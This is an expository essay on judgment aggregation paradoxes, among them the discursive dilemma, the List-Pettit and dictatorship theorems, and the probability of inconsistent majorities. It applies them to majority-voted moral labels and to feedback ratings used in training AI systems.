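# Judgment Aggregation Paradoxes in Majority-Voted Moral Verdicts

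## Majority labels and connected moral questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can reach consistent judgments on several connected propositions, given the judgments of its members. It is part of social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions, and it grew out of a paradox about majority voting. People who each hold consistent views can reach majority verdicts that contradict one another if they vote on one question at a time. Legal scholars encountered the paradox in courts with more than one judge, but it arises just as readily when people vote on moral questions, including questions whose answers later serve as labels for training machine-learning systems.

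A simple way to make moral labels is to ask several raters a yes-or-no question, such as "Was it wrong of her to read the letter?", and keep the answer that more than half of them give. An odd number of raters rules out ties. The process then repeats for the next question. The hope is that if one rater misreads the story or another answers carelessly, the rest will outvote them.

Grossi and Pigozzi (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation*, trace the idea that groups decide better than individuals to Rousseau and Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Condorcet's jury theorem makes the idea precise. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each of three raters finds it with probability 0.8, with independent errors. The majority is then right with probability 0.896 (0.512 that all three are right plus 0.384 that exactly two are). With five raters the probability rises to about 0.94, and it approaches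 1 as the number of raters grows. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw on related work in expecting wider input to make feedback to AI systems more accurate on questions of truthfulness, and add that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

The theorem's assumptions are open to doubt in ethics. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers at all, and raters with a similar upbringing may well share their mistakes. Even if every assumption holds, the theorem's guarantee applies to each question separately. Majority answers that are all correct cannot contradict one another, but a set of answers can be inconsistent even when each one is very likely to be correct.

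### The silent doctor

A doctor learns that a patient is seriously ill and does not tell her. Three raters judge whether the patient had a right to know her diagnosis (p), whether the doctor had no stronger duty to withhold it (q), and whether the doctor did wrong by staying silent (r). All three agree that the doctor did wrong if and only if p and q are both true.

| | Right to know (p) | No stronger duty (q) | Doctor did wrong (r) |
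|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |
| Vote share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each rater's row is consistent. Rater 2 thinks some weightier duty excused the silence, and Rater 3 thinks the patient had no right to know, so both judge that the doctor did nothing wrong. But by majority label, the patient had a right to know, nothing outweighed it, and the doctor did nothing wrong in keeping the diagnosis from her. Those three verdicts are inconsistent by the standard all three raters share.

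*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out most of the standard vocabulary for this case. The agenda is the set of propositions on which people give verdicts, together with their negations. Here it contains p, q, r and their negations. A judgment set contains all the propositions on the agenda that one rater, or the group, accepts. Rater 2's judgment set is p, not-q, not-r. It is complete because it contains either the proposition or its negation for every question, and consistent because its members can all be true together under the connecting rule, "r exactly when p and q". In this rule, p and q are the premises and r is the conclusion. Question-by-question majority, the procedure that produced the majority row, accepts each proposition exactly when more than half of the raters accept it. When consistent raters produce inconsistent majorities in this way, the result is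 called a discursive dilemma.

The paradox arises from the set p, q, not-r, whose members cannot all be true, although any two of them can be. Logicians call such a set minimally inconsistent. If the raters had voted on only two incompatible propositions, majorities could not have accepted both, because any two majorities of the same raters share at least one rater, who would have had to contradict himself. Three majorities need not all have a rater in common, so they can accept all three propositions without any rater contradicting himself.

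List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain the mechanism roughly as follows. A different majority accepts each premise, and only a minority of the group accepts both. Raters 1 and 2 form the majority for p, Raters 1 and 3 form the majority for q, and only Rater 1 accepts both.

A little algebra shows how general this is. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, observe that a connecting rule of this form leaves only four consistent and complete judgment sets. Let x be the fraction of raters who accept p, q and r, let y be the fraction who accept only p, z the fraction who accept only q, and u the fraction who accept none of the three. The vote shares are then

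- for p: x + y
- for q: x + z
- for r: x

Ties aside, the dilemma arises exactly when x + y and x + z are both above one half while x is below it. The group can never condemn the doctor while denying one of the grounds for condemning him, because everyone who accepts r also accepts p and q, so any majority for r is also a majority for each premise. The dilemma can arise even when both premises pass by wide margins. If 48 raters in a hundred accept everything, 26 accept only p and 26 accept only q, each premise passes with 74 votes but the conclusion fails with 48.

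The vote shares, by contrast, are probabilistically coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability when read as probabilities of connected propositions. A rater picked at random from the three has a 2/3 chance of accepting p, a 2/3 chance of accepting q, and a 1/3 chance of accepting r, which amounts to accepting both premises. The contradiction appears only when the majority rule turns each share into a yes or no.

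With three premises, a majority can accept each premise even though everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice. This could not happen with two premises, because the two majorities would share at least one member, who would accept both premises and therefore the conclusion.

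List and Pettit point out that the pattern does not depend on "and" either. Suppose an act is wrong exactly when it broke a promise or hurt someone. The first rater thinks it only broke a promise, the second thinks it only hurt someone, and the third thinks it did neither. Majority voting then labels the act wrong, but also labels it as breaking no promise and hurting no one.

### When the principle goes to the vote

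Putting the connecting rule to a vote does not help avoid contradictions. In the doctor's case, every rater accepts the rule but none votes on it. A critic might attribute the contradiction to that arrangement, since the three labels conflict only when combined with the rule. Real raters may well not share a rule.

| | All lies are wrong | This was a lie | This was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
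| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Rater 2 thinks that all lies are wrong but that this remark was not a lie (perhaps it was a joke that misfired). Rater 3 thinks that it was a lie but a harmless one, and so rejects the principle that all lies are wrong. Each rater's views are consistent. Yet according to the majority labels, all lies are wrong, this remark was a lie, and it was not wrong. These three labels are logically inconsistent, whatever moral theory one holds.

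The pattern of votes matches one of List's examples, in which the members of a government vote on whether they can afford a budget deficit, whether they should spend more on health care if they can afford one, and whether they should spend more on health care. The logical connection between the questions about lying is looser than in the doctor's case. Someone who denies that all lies are wrong may still think this one wrong, and so may someone who denies that it was a lie, because acts can be wrong for other reasons. Logic rules out only one of the eight ways to answer the three questions, the combination yes, yes, no, while the connecting rule in the doctor's case rules out four. A single forbidden combination is enough for a paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) opens with a rule of this looser kind and defines a paradox as any case where every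 individual ballot satisfies a constraint and the collective outcome violates it.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent labels in a dataset that mixes general norms with verdicts on particular cases, and also in one that holds only verdicts on cases, if some of those verdicts are grounds for others. List notes that there is no risk of inconsistency when people vote on a single proposition or on several logically unconnected ones. This exception covers few moral labels, because people who call an act wrong can usually say what made it wrong, and that reason can also be put to a vote.

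### From courts to a general theory

The oldest related problem concerns rankings. In 1785 Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Suppose three raters rank wrongs from worst to least bad. The first ranks them lying, theft, promise-breaking; the second theft, promise-breaking, lying; and the third promise-breaking, lying, theft. By two votes to one, lying is worse than theft, theft is worse than promise-breaking, and promise-breaking is worse than lying. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, stresses that Condorcet treated a preference as the acceptance of certain propositions and called the set that the majority chose an "inconsistent system". On that reading, Condorcet was already studying logical consistency, with rankings as one instance.

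Closer forerunners include Poisson, who made a similar observation in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, who described the problem in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Vacca's paper appeared in English only in 2013, as *Individual opinions and collective deliberations*. In 1952 the French mathematician Georges Guilbaud recognized how general the problem was. He argued that any logical relation between questions amounts to a list of possible and impossible combinations of answers, and that "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement" (translation given by Camps and colleagues). The later founders of the field did not know his work.

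The modern discussion began with two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied appeal courts. In their best-known example, three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is therefore liable, and they vote in the doctor pattern. Most writers, including List, trace the paradox to their 1986 article, but Mongin insists that it first appears in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser and becomes central only in the pair's 1993 article. He also reports that they invented the contract case because they found the real cases they examined too intricate to be strikingly paradoxical. A clean example from a real court would have been stronger evidence that the pattern matters in practice.

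In 2001 the philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts and named it the "discursive dilemma". It can face any group that has to give reasons for its decisions, such as a review panel, a regulator, a political party or a church. It can also develop over a series of votes. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must then decide in September whether to cut other spending. Nobody considered the three questions together, but the earlier votes bear on the last one. Labels that arrive in batches can be connected in the same way.

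Pettit's dilemma is that a group must either let its members' votes settle each question and risk holding an irrational set of views, or ensure that its views are rational and sometimes overrule a majority. In 2002 List and Pettit gave the first formal model of the problem and proved that it affects every procedure that shares a few features with majority voting.

### Two problems under one name

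Many writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably. Mongin thinks this a mistake, and his reasons bear on moral labels.

Kornhauser and Sager define the doctrinal paradox as a disagreement between two methods of reaching a verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, a court takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the conclusion and reaches no collective verdict on the premises. In the contract case, a court using the first procedure finds the defendant liable and a court using the second finds him not liable, though neither verdict contradicts itself. There are good arguments for both methods, since deciding on the conclusion respects each judge's final opinion of the case, while deciding on the premises gives the court reasons for its ruling. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment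 Aggregation*, remarks that the legal literature has found no clear-cut solution, and that this casts doubt on the belief that courts with several judges are wiser than a single judge, for whom the two methods always agree.

The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within one set of collective judgments. List and Pettit derive it by treating the legal doctrine as another proposition for the court to vote on. The judges accept the doctrine unanimously, so the court holds that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach, that there is no liability, and that a valid contract and a breach together entail liability. These judgments are inconsistent whether or not anyone specifies which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion.

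List counts this reformulation as a gain in generality, and the lie example supports him, since the contradiction there is plain however one sorts the three propositions. Mongin agrees that the reformulation made a fruitful theory possible, but he objects that it discards the distinction between the issues and the case, which gave the judges' problem its structure. He also objects that it depends on unargued assumptions about the doctrine, namely that a formula of elementary logic can express it and that the judges should settle it by the same vote as the facts. It also treats the doctrine as a proposition, something true or false, when it may instead be a command or a rule.

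The same doubts apply to moral principles. A rater who answers "yes" to "all lies are wrong" may mean it only as a rule of thumb, in which case the inconsistency in the majority row is partly due to how the question was written. The doctor's case is less open to this objection, because the raters agree on how the grounds settle that particular case. Both paradoxes affect people who assemble labels, but at different stages. The discursive dilemma appears as soon as all the majority labels are in one file. The doctrinal paradox arises earlier, when the builder chooses which questions to ask, because a builder who collects only overall verdicts and one who collects only grounds can get opposite labels for the same act from the same raters.

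Conitzer and colleagues carry the example over to AI systems. Suppose people broadly agree that a system should give an output if and only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator finds a certain output safe but unhelpful, a second finds it helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it both safe and helpful. Majorities then hold that the output is safe, that it is helpful, and that the system should not give it. Conitzer and colleagues invented the case to illustrate a risk that social choice theory already has ways to handle, and they do not claim to have found it in any company's data. The setting is still realistic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of a model's outputs shape its later behaviour, some developers collect separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity, while others ask only which output is better.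 With these three evaluators, a developer who approves any output that wins separate majorities on safety and helpfulness would approve this one, but a developer who asks only whether the system should give it would train the system to withhold it.

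## What the impossibility theorems prove

In the doctor's case, majority voting turned three consistent judgment sets into an inconsistent one. Possible repairs to the voting rule include requiring more than a bare majority and giving experienced raters extra votes. A theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 rules out a large class of such repairs, and later theorems enlarged the class.

### The List-Pettit theorem

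The theorem concerns procedures that take one judgment set from each rater and return one judgment set for the group. List and Pettit ask whether any such procedure can meet four demands.

Universal domain requires the procedure to work whatever the raters think, as long as each rater's judgment set is consistent and complete. It cannot discard Rater 3's answers because combining them with Rater 2's gives an inconsistent result. Collective rationality requires the group's judgment set to be consistent and complete too. The group must answer yes or no on p, q and r, and its answers must respect the connecting rule. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when raters exchange judgment sets, so it can depend on how many raters think the patient had a right to know, but not on which raters they are.

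Systematicity is a stronger condition. It requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on which raters accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition on the agenda. If two votes out of three are enough to establish that the patient had a right to know, then two votes are also enough to establish that the doctor did wrong, or that he did not, because the agenda includes negations.

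If an agenda contains two logically independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negations of all three, no procedure for two or more raters meets all four demands. In the doctor's case, r serves as the conjunction, so not-r means "not both p and q".

The proof can be shown with the doctor's case, where p, q and "not both" each have exactly two supporters among the three raters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. Two supporters are therefore enough for all three propositions or for none. If two are enough, the group accepts all three, which cannot all be true. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three. Since its judgments must be complete, it then accepts not-p, not-q, and "both p and q", which cannot all be true either.

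The argument extends to five raters by adding one who accepts both p and q and another who rejects both. The first supports p and q, and the second supports "not both", so each of the three propositions now has three supporters out of five. Every further pair of this kind adds one supporter to each proposition. The three propositions can therefore have equal support for any odd number of raters, and the group must then accept all three or reject all three.

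The proof is simpler still for an even number of raters. If half accept p and half reject it, p and not-p have equally many supporters, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. List and Pettit add that the theorem is not a trivial consequence of ties, because the proof for an odd number of raters involves none.

The argument does not depend on the majority threshold, so it applies equally to a rule that requires unanimity, and even to the perverse rule of accepting whatever a minority believes. A rule that requires more than two thirds of the votes avoids contradiction in the doctor's case only because it leaves the group with no verdict on any of the three questions. Weighting the raters unequally does not help either. Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006, as Mongin reports, that the impossibility still holds if anonymity is replaced with the much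 weaker condition that there is no dictator, meaning no rater whose judgment set the group always adopts whatever the others think.

### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting may work well on an agenda without anything like a conjunction. In 2007, the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found that consistent raters can produce inconsistent majorities if and only if some minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has three or more members. Nehring and Puppe say that agendas with no such set have the "median property". *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) and *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) also use the term.

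Grandi gives a direct proof that, with an odd number of consistent raters, majority verdicts are consistent on any agenda whose minimally inconsistent sets have at most two propositions. Suppose the verdicts were inconsistent. We could then remove propositions one at a time until removing any more would restore consistency, which would leave a minimally inconsistent set. That set can't be a single self-contradictory proposition, because no consistent rater accepts one. It can't be a pair either, because the majorities for the two propositions would share a rater, who would then be inconsistent. The set would therefore need at least three propositions, which the agenda rules out.

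Now suppose that some minimally inconsistent set has at least three members. Rater 1 rejects one member and accepts the rest, Rater 2 rejects only a second member, and Rater 3 rejects only a third. Each rater is consistent, because removing any member of the set makes the rest consistent. But two of the three raters accept each of the rejected propositions, and all three accept any others, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. With more raters, one can repeat the three judgment sets in rotation.

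Anyone who knows how the questions are connected can apply this test before collecting any votes. Here are the results for some common moral agendas, assuming that raters agree about the connections.

| Questions on the agenda | Largest minimally inconsistent set | Can majorities conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated cases | A verdict and its negation | No |
| Whether reading one letter was wrong, and whether reading the whole bundle was | "One was wrong", "the bundle was not" | No |
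| An act and several grounds, any of which is enough to make it wrong | One ground, "not wrong" | No |
| The same act, where these are the only possible grounds | "Wrong", and the denial of every ground | Yes, with two or more grounds |
| An act that is wrong exactly when two conditions both hold | Both conditions, "not wrong" | Yes |
| A principle, and verdicts on acts that everyone agrees fall under it | The principle, "this act was not wrong" | No |
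| A principle, whether an act falls under it, and a verdict on the act | The principle, "it falls under it", "not wrong" | Yes |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the list of grounds is exhaustive. If breaking a promise and hurting someone are each enough to make an act wrong, but other things could also make it wrong, the conflict cannot arise. Any majority that finds a broken promise would share at least one member with any majority that clears the act, and that member's judgments would be inconsistent. If nothing else could make the act wrong, the "or" version of the dilemma returns.

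The sixth row is safe because the raters do not vote on whether the acts fall under the principle. Suppose they all agree that three remarks were lies, and they vote on whether all lies are wrong and whether each remark was wrong. No rater can consistently accept the principle and excuse one of the remarks, so there cannot be a majority for the principle and also a majority for excusing a remark. The result changes if the general question is only about these three remarks ("Was every one of them wrong?"). If three raters each excuse a different remark, a majority finds each remark wrong, but all three raters answer no to the general question.

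Contradictions also arise when no answer is a reason for any other. Grandi describes elections in which the budget covers only two of three projects, each voter approves two, and each project gets majority approval. The moral counterpart is a hospital with two doses of a drug and three patients who need it. If each of three raters thinks a different pair of patients ought to receive the doses, the majority verdict is that every patient ought to receive one, although there are only two.

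Another case in Grandi's paper goes back to Moisei Ostrogorski's 1902 criticism of political parties. Suppose raters judge whether a company's conduct was dishonest, harmful or unfair, and call it unacceptable overall exactly when at least two of the three charges hold.

| | Dishonest | Harmful | Unfair | Unacceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | no |
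| Rater 3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Raters 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The company is found guilty on every charge by three votes to two, but acceptable overall by the same margin. A scoring sheet can produce this kind of inconsistency whenever it asks for a verdict on each component and an overall verdict that depends on how many components fail.

### Judging each question separately

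The weak point of List and Pettit's theorem is systematicity. They admit that it is more controversial than their other conditions, and Mongin argues that it has no moral or rational justification of its own. It ignores what propositions mean and treats premises and conclusions alike, even though premises are reasons for conclusions. For example, a group might reasonably require more votes to call someone a murderer than to find that he was in the room.

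Later theorems therefore rely on a weaker condition called independence. The group's verdict on each proposition must still depend only on the raters' verdicts on that proposition, but different propositions may have different rules. Someone aggregating moral labels could require a two-thirds majority for "wrong" and a bare majority for "lie". Any labelling process that settles each question without reference to the others satisfies independence.

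*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) questions whether a group ought to satisfy independence, since this means ignoring people's judgments on other questions that seem relevant to the one being decided. It identifies resistance to manipulation as the best reason to do so. Without independence, whoever sets the agenda may be able to reverse a verdict by adding or withdrawing another question, and a rater may be able to get his way on one question by misreporting his view of another. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, adds that independent rules are easy to calculate and to justify to the public, and that they suit groups that take decisions at different times. However, Mongin reports that Cariani, Pauly and Snyder showed that someone who chooses the language of the questions can still influence the outcome under independence.

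Replacing systematicity with independence still often leads to dictatorship. Between 2002 and 2010, Nehring and Puppe proved a first version of the main theorem, which also required that extra supporters never harm a proposition's chances, and Dietrich and List, and separately Dokow and Holzman, removed that requirement for most agendas. Under their theorem, when an agenda has dense enough logical connections, only dictatorships satisfy independence, universal domain, collective rationality and the condition that the group accepts any proposition that every rater accepts.

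An agenda is "dense enough" if it is path-connected, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including from each proposition to its own negation. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, combined with further propositions on the agenda, entails the second. These further propositions must all be needed for the entailment, and they must be compatible both with the first proposition and with the denial of the second.

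The doctor's case becomes path-connected when the raters also vote on the connecting rule. Two steps then lead from "she had no right to know" to its opposite. First, "she had no right to know" and "the doctor did wrong" together entail that the rule is false, because under the rule there is wrongdoing only where there was a right. Second, "the rule is false" and "the doctor did nothing wrong" together entail that she had a right to know, because if the doctor is innocent, the rule can fail only when both its conditions hold.

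Such chains force the group to treat all propositions alike. Suppose the group denies her right to know whenever exactly the raters in some set C deny it. Now suppose the members of C deny her right and reject the rule, everyone else affirms both, and all raters think the doctor did wrong. Each rater is consistent. The group denies the right because C does, and holds that the doctor did wrong because the raters are unanimous, so it must reject the rule. Only the members of C rejected the rule, so by independence the group must reject it whenever they alone do. A similar step shows that their votes are also enough for the group to affirm her right to know. Chains of this sort connect all the propositions, so a set of raters that can carry one proposition can carry any of them, which means that systematicity follows from independence on this agenda.

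A dictator now emerges in a few lines. Call a set of raters winning if the group accepts whatever exactly those raters accept.

- Of any set and the set of remaining raters, exactly one is winning, since the group must accept either p or not-p and cannot accept both.
- If C and D are winning, so are the raters they have in common. Let everyone accept the connecting rule, let exactly C accept p, and let exactly D accept q. Then exactly the shared members accept r. The group accepts the rule, p and q, so it must accept r.

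By the second point, the raters who belong to every winning set form a winning set themselves. There must be at least one such rater, because the set of all raters wins and the empty set therefore loses. If there were two, Ann and Ben, then either Ann alone would be a winning set, which leaves out Ben, or everyone except Ann would be, which leaves out Ann. Both are impossible, because Ann and Ben belong to every winning set, so there is only one such rater. A set without her never wins, so every set that includes her wins, because the remaining raters lose. The group therefore accepts exactly what she accepts. Mathematicians call such a family of sets an ultrafilter, and Mongin credits Guilbaud with first bringing the idea to the study of group decisions in 1952.

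Dietrich and List's theorem and Dokow and Holzman's have one more condition, which excludes some unusual exceptions. The agenda must contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates two of its members. In the doctor's case, negating p and q turns the set p, q and not-r into not-p, not-q and not-r, which is consistent. The condition fails if a deal is unfair exactly when one of the two parties cheated and the other did not. Three raters can then reach consistent verdicts by accepting a proposition whenever an odd number of them accept it. This rule is independent and has no dictator, but nobody would want it, because a second supporter turns acceptance into rejection.

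### If the connecting rule is not up for a vote

The dictatorship theorem does not apply to the original form of the doctor's case, where the raters share the connecting rule and vote only on p, q and r. That agenda is not path-connected, as Mongin points out for the equivalent court case, because chains lead from the positive propositions to the negative ones but none lead back.

According to Nehama, the only independent and consistent rules for such an agenda are oligarchies, apart from rules under which some question always gets the same answer. In an oligarchy, the group accepts each of p, q and r exactly when every member of the same fixed subgroup accepts it. If the subgroup has one member, the rule is a dictatorship. If it includes everyone, each proposition needs a unanimous vote.

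The unanimous version treats all raters equally and always gives complete and consistent verdicts. List and Pettit's theorem does not rule it out because it violates systematicity, requiring every vote for "the doctor did wrong" but only one for "the doctor did nothing wrong". In the original example, its verdicts are that the patient had no right to know, that the doctor had a stronger duty to stay silent, and that he did nothing wrong. Two of the three raters reject the first verdict, and two reject the second.

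The example about lying allows more because it has only one forbidden combination. Suppose "all lies are wrong", "this was a lie" and "this was not wrong" each need more than two thirds of the votes to pass, and the negation passes otherwise. The group can then never accept all three. But on the votes in that example, the rule reverses the majority on every question, so the group holds that not all lies are wrong, that the remark was not a lie, and that it was wrong.

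Another theorem of Mongin's, from 2008, weakens independence further by applying it only to the basic propositions. On suitable agendas, dictatorship still follows if the group must respect unanimity on all propositions, including compound ones. Suppose three raters are judging what a woman did with a letter. One thinks she was wrong only to open it, another only to hide it, and the third only to lie about it. A majority of two to one clears her on each count, although all three raters think she did something wrong. Mongin blames the demand to respect unanimity, and calls the agreement spurious because the raters have incompatible reasons for it. One might reply that three people who all think she did wrong have some claim to a verdict that she did, whatever their reasons. Either way, restricting separate votes to the basic questions does not remove the problem as long as unanimous overall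 verdicts are binding.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

The three majority verdicts in Condorcet's cycle among lying, theft and promise-breaking form a minimally inconsistent set, so Nehring and Puppe's test predicts the cycle too. Grandi shows that if the raters vote on whether lying is worse than theft, whether theft is worse than promise-breaking, and whether lying is worse than promise-breaking, their answers exactly reproduce the pattern of votes in the doctor's case.

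The economist Kenneth Arrow generalised Condorcet's paradox in 1951, much as List and Pettit later generalised the discursive dilemma. Arrow considered procedures that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required them to work for all possible individual rankings, to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and to rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships meet all three conditions.

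List and Pettit compared their theorem with Arrow's in a companion paper in 2004. They start from a choice between two alternatives, for which Kenneth May had proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only procedure that meets a short list of attractive conditions. Adding alternatives leads to Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem, while adding connected propositions leads to the discursive dilemma and their own theorem. They conclude that neither theorem follows straightforwardly from the other. Arrow excludes only dictators, whereas List and Pettit require the stronger condition of anonymity, and he does not require systematicity.

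They also found that it is easier to translate preferences into judgments, as Condorcet did, than judgments into preferences. One way to do the second is to treat each whole judgment set as a candidate in an election, but Rater 2's answers about the doctor show only her favourite candidate, not whether she would prefer Rater 1's judgment set to Rater 3's.

Later theorems connected judgment aggregation to Arrow's theorem. In 2007 Dietrich and List showed that an agenda of strict rankings of three or more options meets the conditions of the dictatorship theorem, which therefore implies Arrow's result for such rankings. Arrow's full theorem also allows individuals to be indifferent between options, and Mongin describes the known derivations of that version as subtle but perhaps disappointingly roundabout. The strict version is enough to create a problem for moral labels. If raters judge which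 wrong in each pair is more severe, and each pair's label depends only on the judgments about that pair, the only way to guarantee a coherent ranking while respecting unanimous judgments is to always copy the same rater.

The theorem also covers questions that don't involve ranking. Kasher and Rubinstein studied groups that sort their own members into two categories, when everyone agrees that neither category is empty. Deciding each person's case separately again leads to dictatorship. By the same reasoning, raters who agree that at least one of three drivers was to blame for an accident, and at least one was not, risk contradicting that agreement if they vote on each driver separately. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) treats different ways of making a vague word precise as the voters, and a single privileged way as the dictator.

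### Rules that are consistent almost always

All these theorems require perfect consistency. Someone assembling a large set of labels might accept one contradiction in a million, so it matters whether tolerating a small amount of error would allow better rules. Nehama investigated this for agendas like the doctor's. He assumed that raters form their opinions independently and that each is equally likely to hold any of the consistent judgment sets, and he measured how often a rule gives an inconsistent result.

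Nehama found that, for a given number of raters, an independent rule that is almost always consistent must almost always agree with some independent rule that is always consistent. For the doctor's agenda, the rules that are always consistent and independent are the oligarchies and the rules that always reject both the conclusion and one of its premises. If an independent rule gives inconsistent verdicts with probability ε for n raters, it differs from one of these rules with probability less than 10(n²ε)^(1/5). Nehama obtained a similar result for rules that rarely violate independence.

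This bound is uninformative for small groups. Three raters with four possible judgment sets each can produce only 64 combinations, so a rule that ever fails must fail with probability at least 1/64. Substituting 1/64 into the formula gives a bound of about 6.8, which does not constrain a probability. The bound also weakens as the number of raters grows, which left open the possibility that some attractive rule would become almost perfectly consistent in a very large group.

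Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, closed that gap for rules that treat p, q and r alike. They proved that, for any chosen degree of closeness, a rule with a low enough failure rate must be that close to an oligarchy or to a rule with a constant answer. How low the rate must be does not depend on the number of raters. In their model, each rater is equally likely to accept or reject each premise. Majority voting among three or more raters is not close to any such rule, so its failure rate in that model stays above some fixed positive number no matter how many raters take part. *Classification aggregation* (2026), which proves a related theorem, identifies this independence from the number of voters as the advance over Nehama's work.

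These results come closer to showing how often aggregation fails than the earlier theorems, which prove only that some combination of opinions causes a failure. Under universal domain, one bad combination is enough to disqualify a rule, even if no actual group of raters ever produces it. Nehama's conclusions depend instead on which combinations are likely. He assumes that all opinions are equally likely, which he calls "certainly unrealistic" but defends as the natural choice for proving that failures cannot be too rare. His lower limits on failure still hold, in reduced form, for any distribution that gives every combination at least some fixed fraction of the probability it has under his assumption. They cannot hold for all distributions, because every rule is always consistent under some distribution of opinions. Majority voting, for example, never produces a contradiction among raters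 who all hold the same judgment set.

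## How often majorities should be expected to conflict

How often majority voting produces contradictions depends on which judgment sets the raters hold. The simplest assumption, which Nehama also made, is that each rater independently has an equal chance of holding any of the consistent judgment sets. The doctor's case has four such sets, because a rater may accept both premises (and therefore the conclusion), only p, only q, or neither. Three raters can then hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations.

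To count the combinations that produce a discursive dilemma, look at how many raters accept both premises.

- If two or three raters do, a majority accepts the conclusion as well, and there is no conflict.
- If nobody does, both premises can pass only if two raters accept only p and two others accept only q, which would take four raters.
- If exactly one rater does, each premise needs one more supporter, so one of the other raters must accept only p and the other only q.

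A conflict therefore requires one rater of each kind, as in the original example. Three raters can fill those roles in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so the probability of a conflict is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

The same count for five raters gives 150 of the 1,024 combinations, or 14.6%. For any odd number of raters, each premise is as likely to pass as to fail, and the two votes are independent, so both premises pass a quarter of the time. Both premises pass whenever the conclusion does, so the probability of a conflict is 1/4 minus the probability that the conclusion passes. On average only a quarter of the raters accept the conclusion, so it hardly ever wins a majority in a large panel, and the probability of a conflict approaches 25% as the panel grows. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates 21.6% for 11 raters and 24.9% for 31.

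### What happens as the panel grows

List's model, published in its final form in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), allows the four judgment sets to have any probabilities. Every rater has the same probabilities and judges independently of the others. In a large panel, a conflict is nearly certain if each rater has more than a 50% chance of accepting p, more than a 50% chance of accepting q, and less than a 50% chance of accepting both. The probability of a conflict falls towards zero if either premise has less than a 50% chance of acceptance, or if the two together have more than a 50% chance. By the law of large numbers, vote shares settle close to these probabilities as the panel grows, so the majority almost certainly accepts whatever has more than a 50% chance of acceptance and rejects whatever has less.

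The 25% figure is a special case, because each premise has exactly 50% support when all four combinations of judgments are equally likely. If the chance of accepting both premises rises from 25% to 26% and the chance of accepting neither falls to 24%, each premise has 51% support. List finds that the probability of a conflict is then 34% with 101 raters and 61% with 1,501, and that it approaches 100% as the number of raters grows. If the chances are instead 24% for both, 27% for only p, 25% for only q and 24% for neither, q has 49% support. The probability of a conflict then falls to 17% with 1,501 raters and approaches zero as more are added.

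Few moral premises divide people exactly in half, so suppose 65% of people accept each of two premises, and accepting one makes a person no more or less likely to accept the other. Then 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, accept both, so a conclusion that people accept only if they accept both premises lacks a majority even though each premise has one.

With more premises, majorities can conflict even when agreement on each premise is much higher. Suppose a patient's consent to an operation was valid exactly when she was informed, understood what she heard, was competent to decide, was free from pressure, and actually agreed. If 85% of people accept each of these five premises independently, only 0.85⁵, or about 44%, accept all five. Most people therefore reject the conclusion that her consent was valid, even though only 15% reject any given premise. The table gives the probability of a conflict for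 panels of different sizes.

| Raters | Two premises, all four judgment sets equally likely | Two premises, 65% support each | Five premises, 85% support each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 32% |
| 11 | 22% | 43% | 64% |
| 101 | 25% | 94% | 87% |
| 1,001 | 25% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 101 raters, a conflict is less likely for the five premises than for the two at 65%. Expected support for the conclusion is 44% with the five premises and 42% with the two, so the conclusion is more likely to win a majority by chance with the five.

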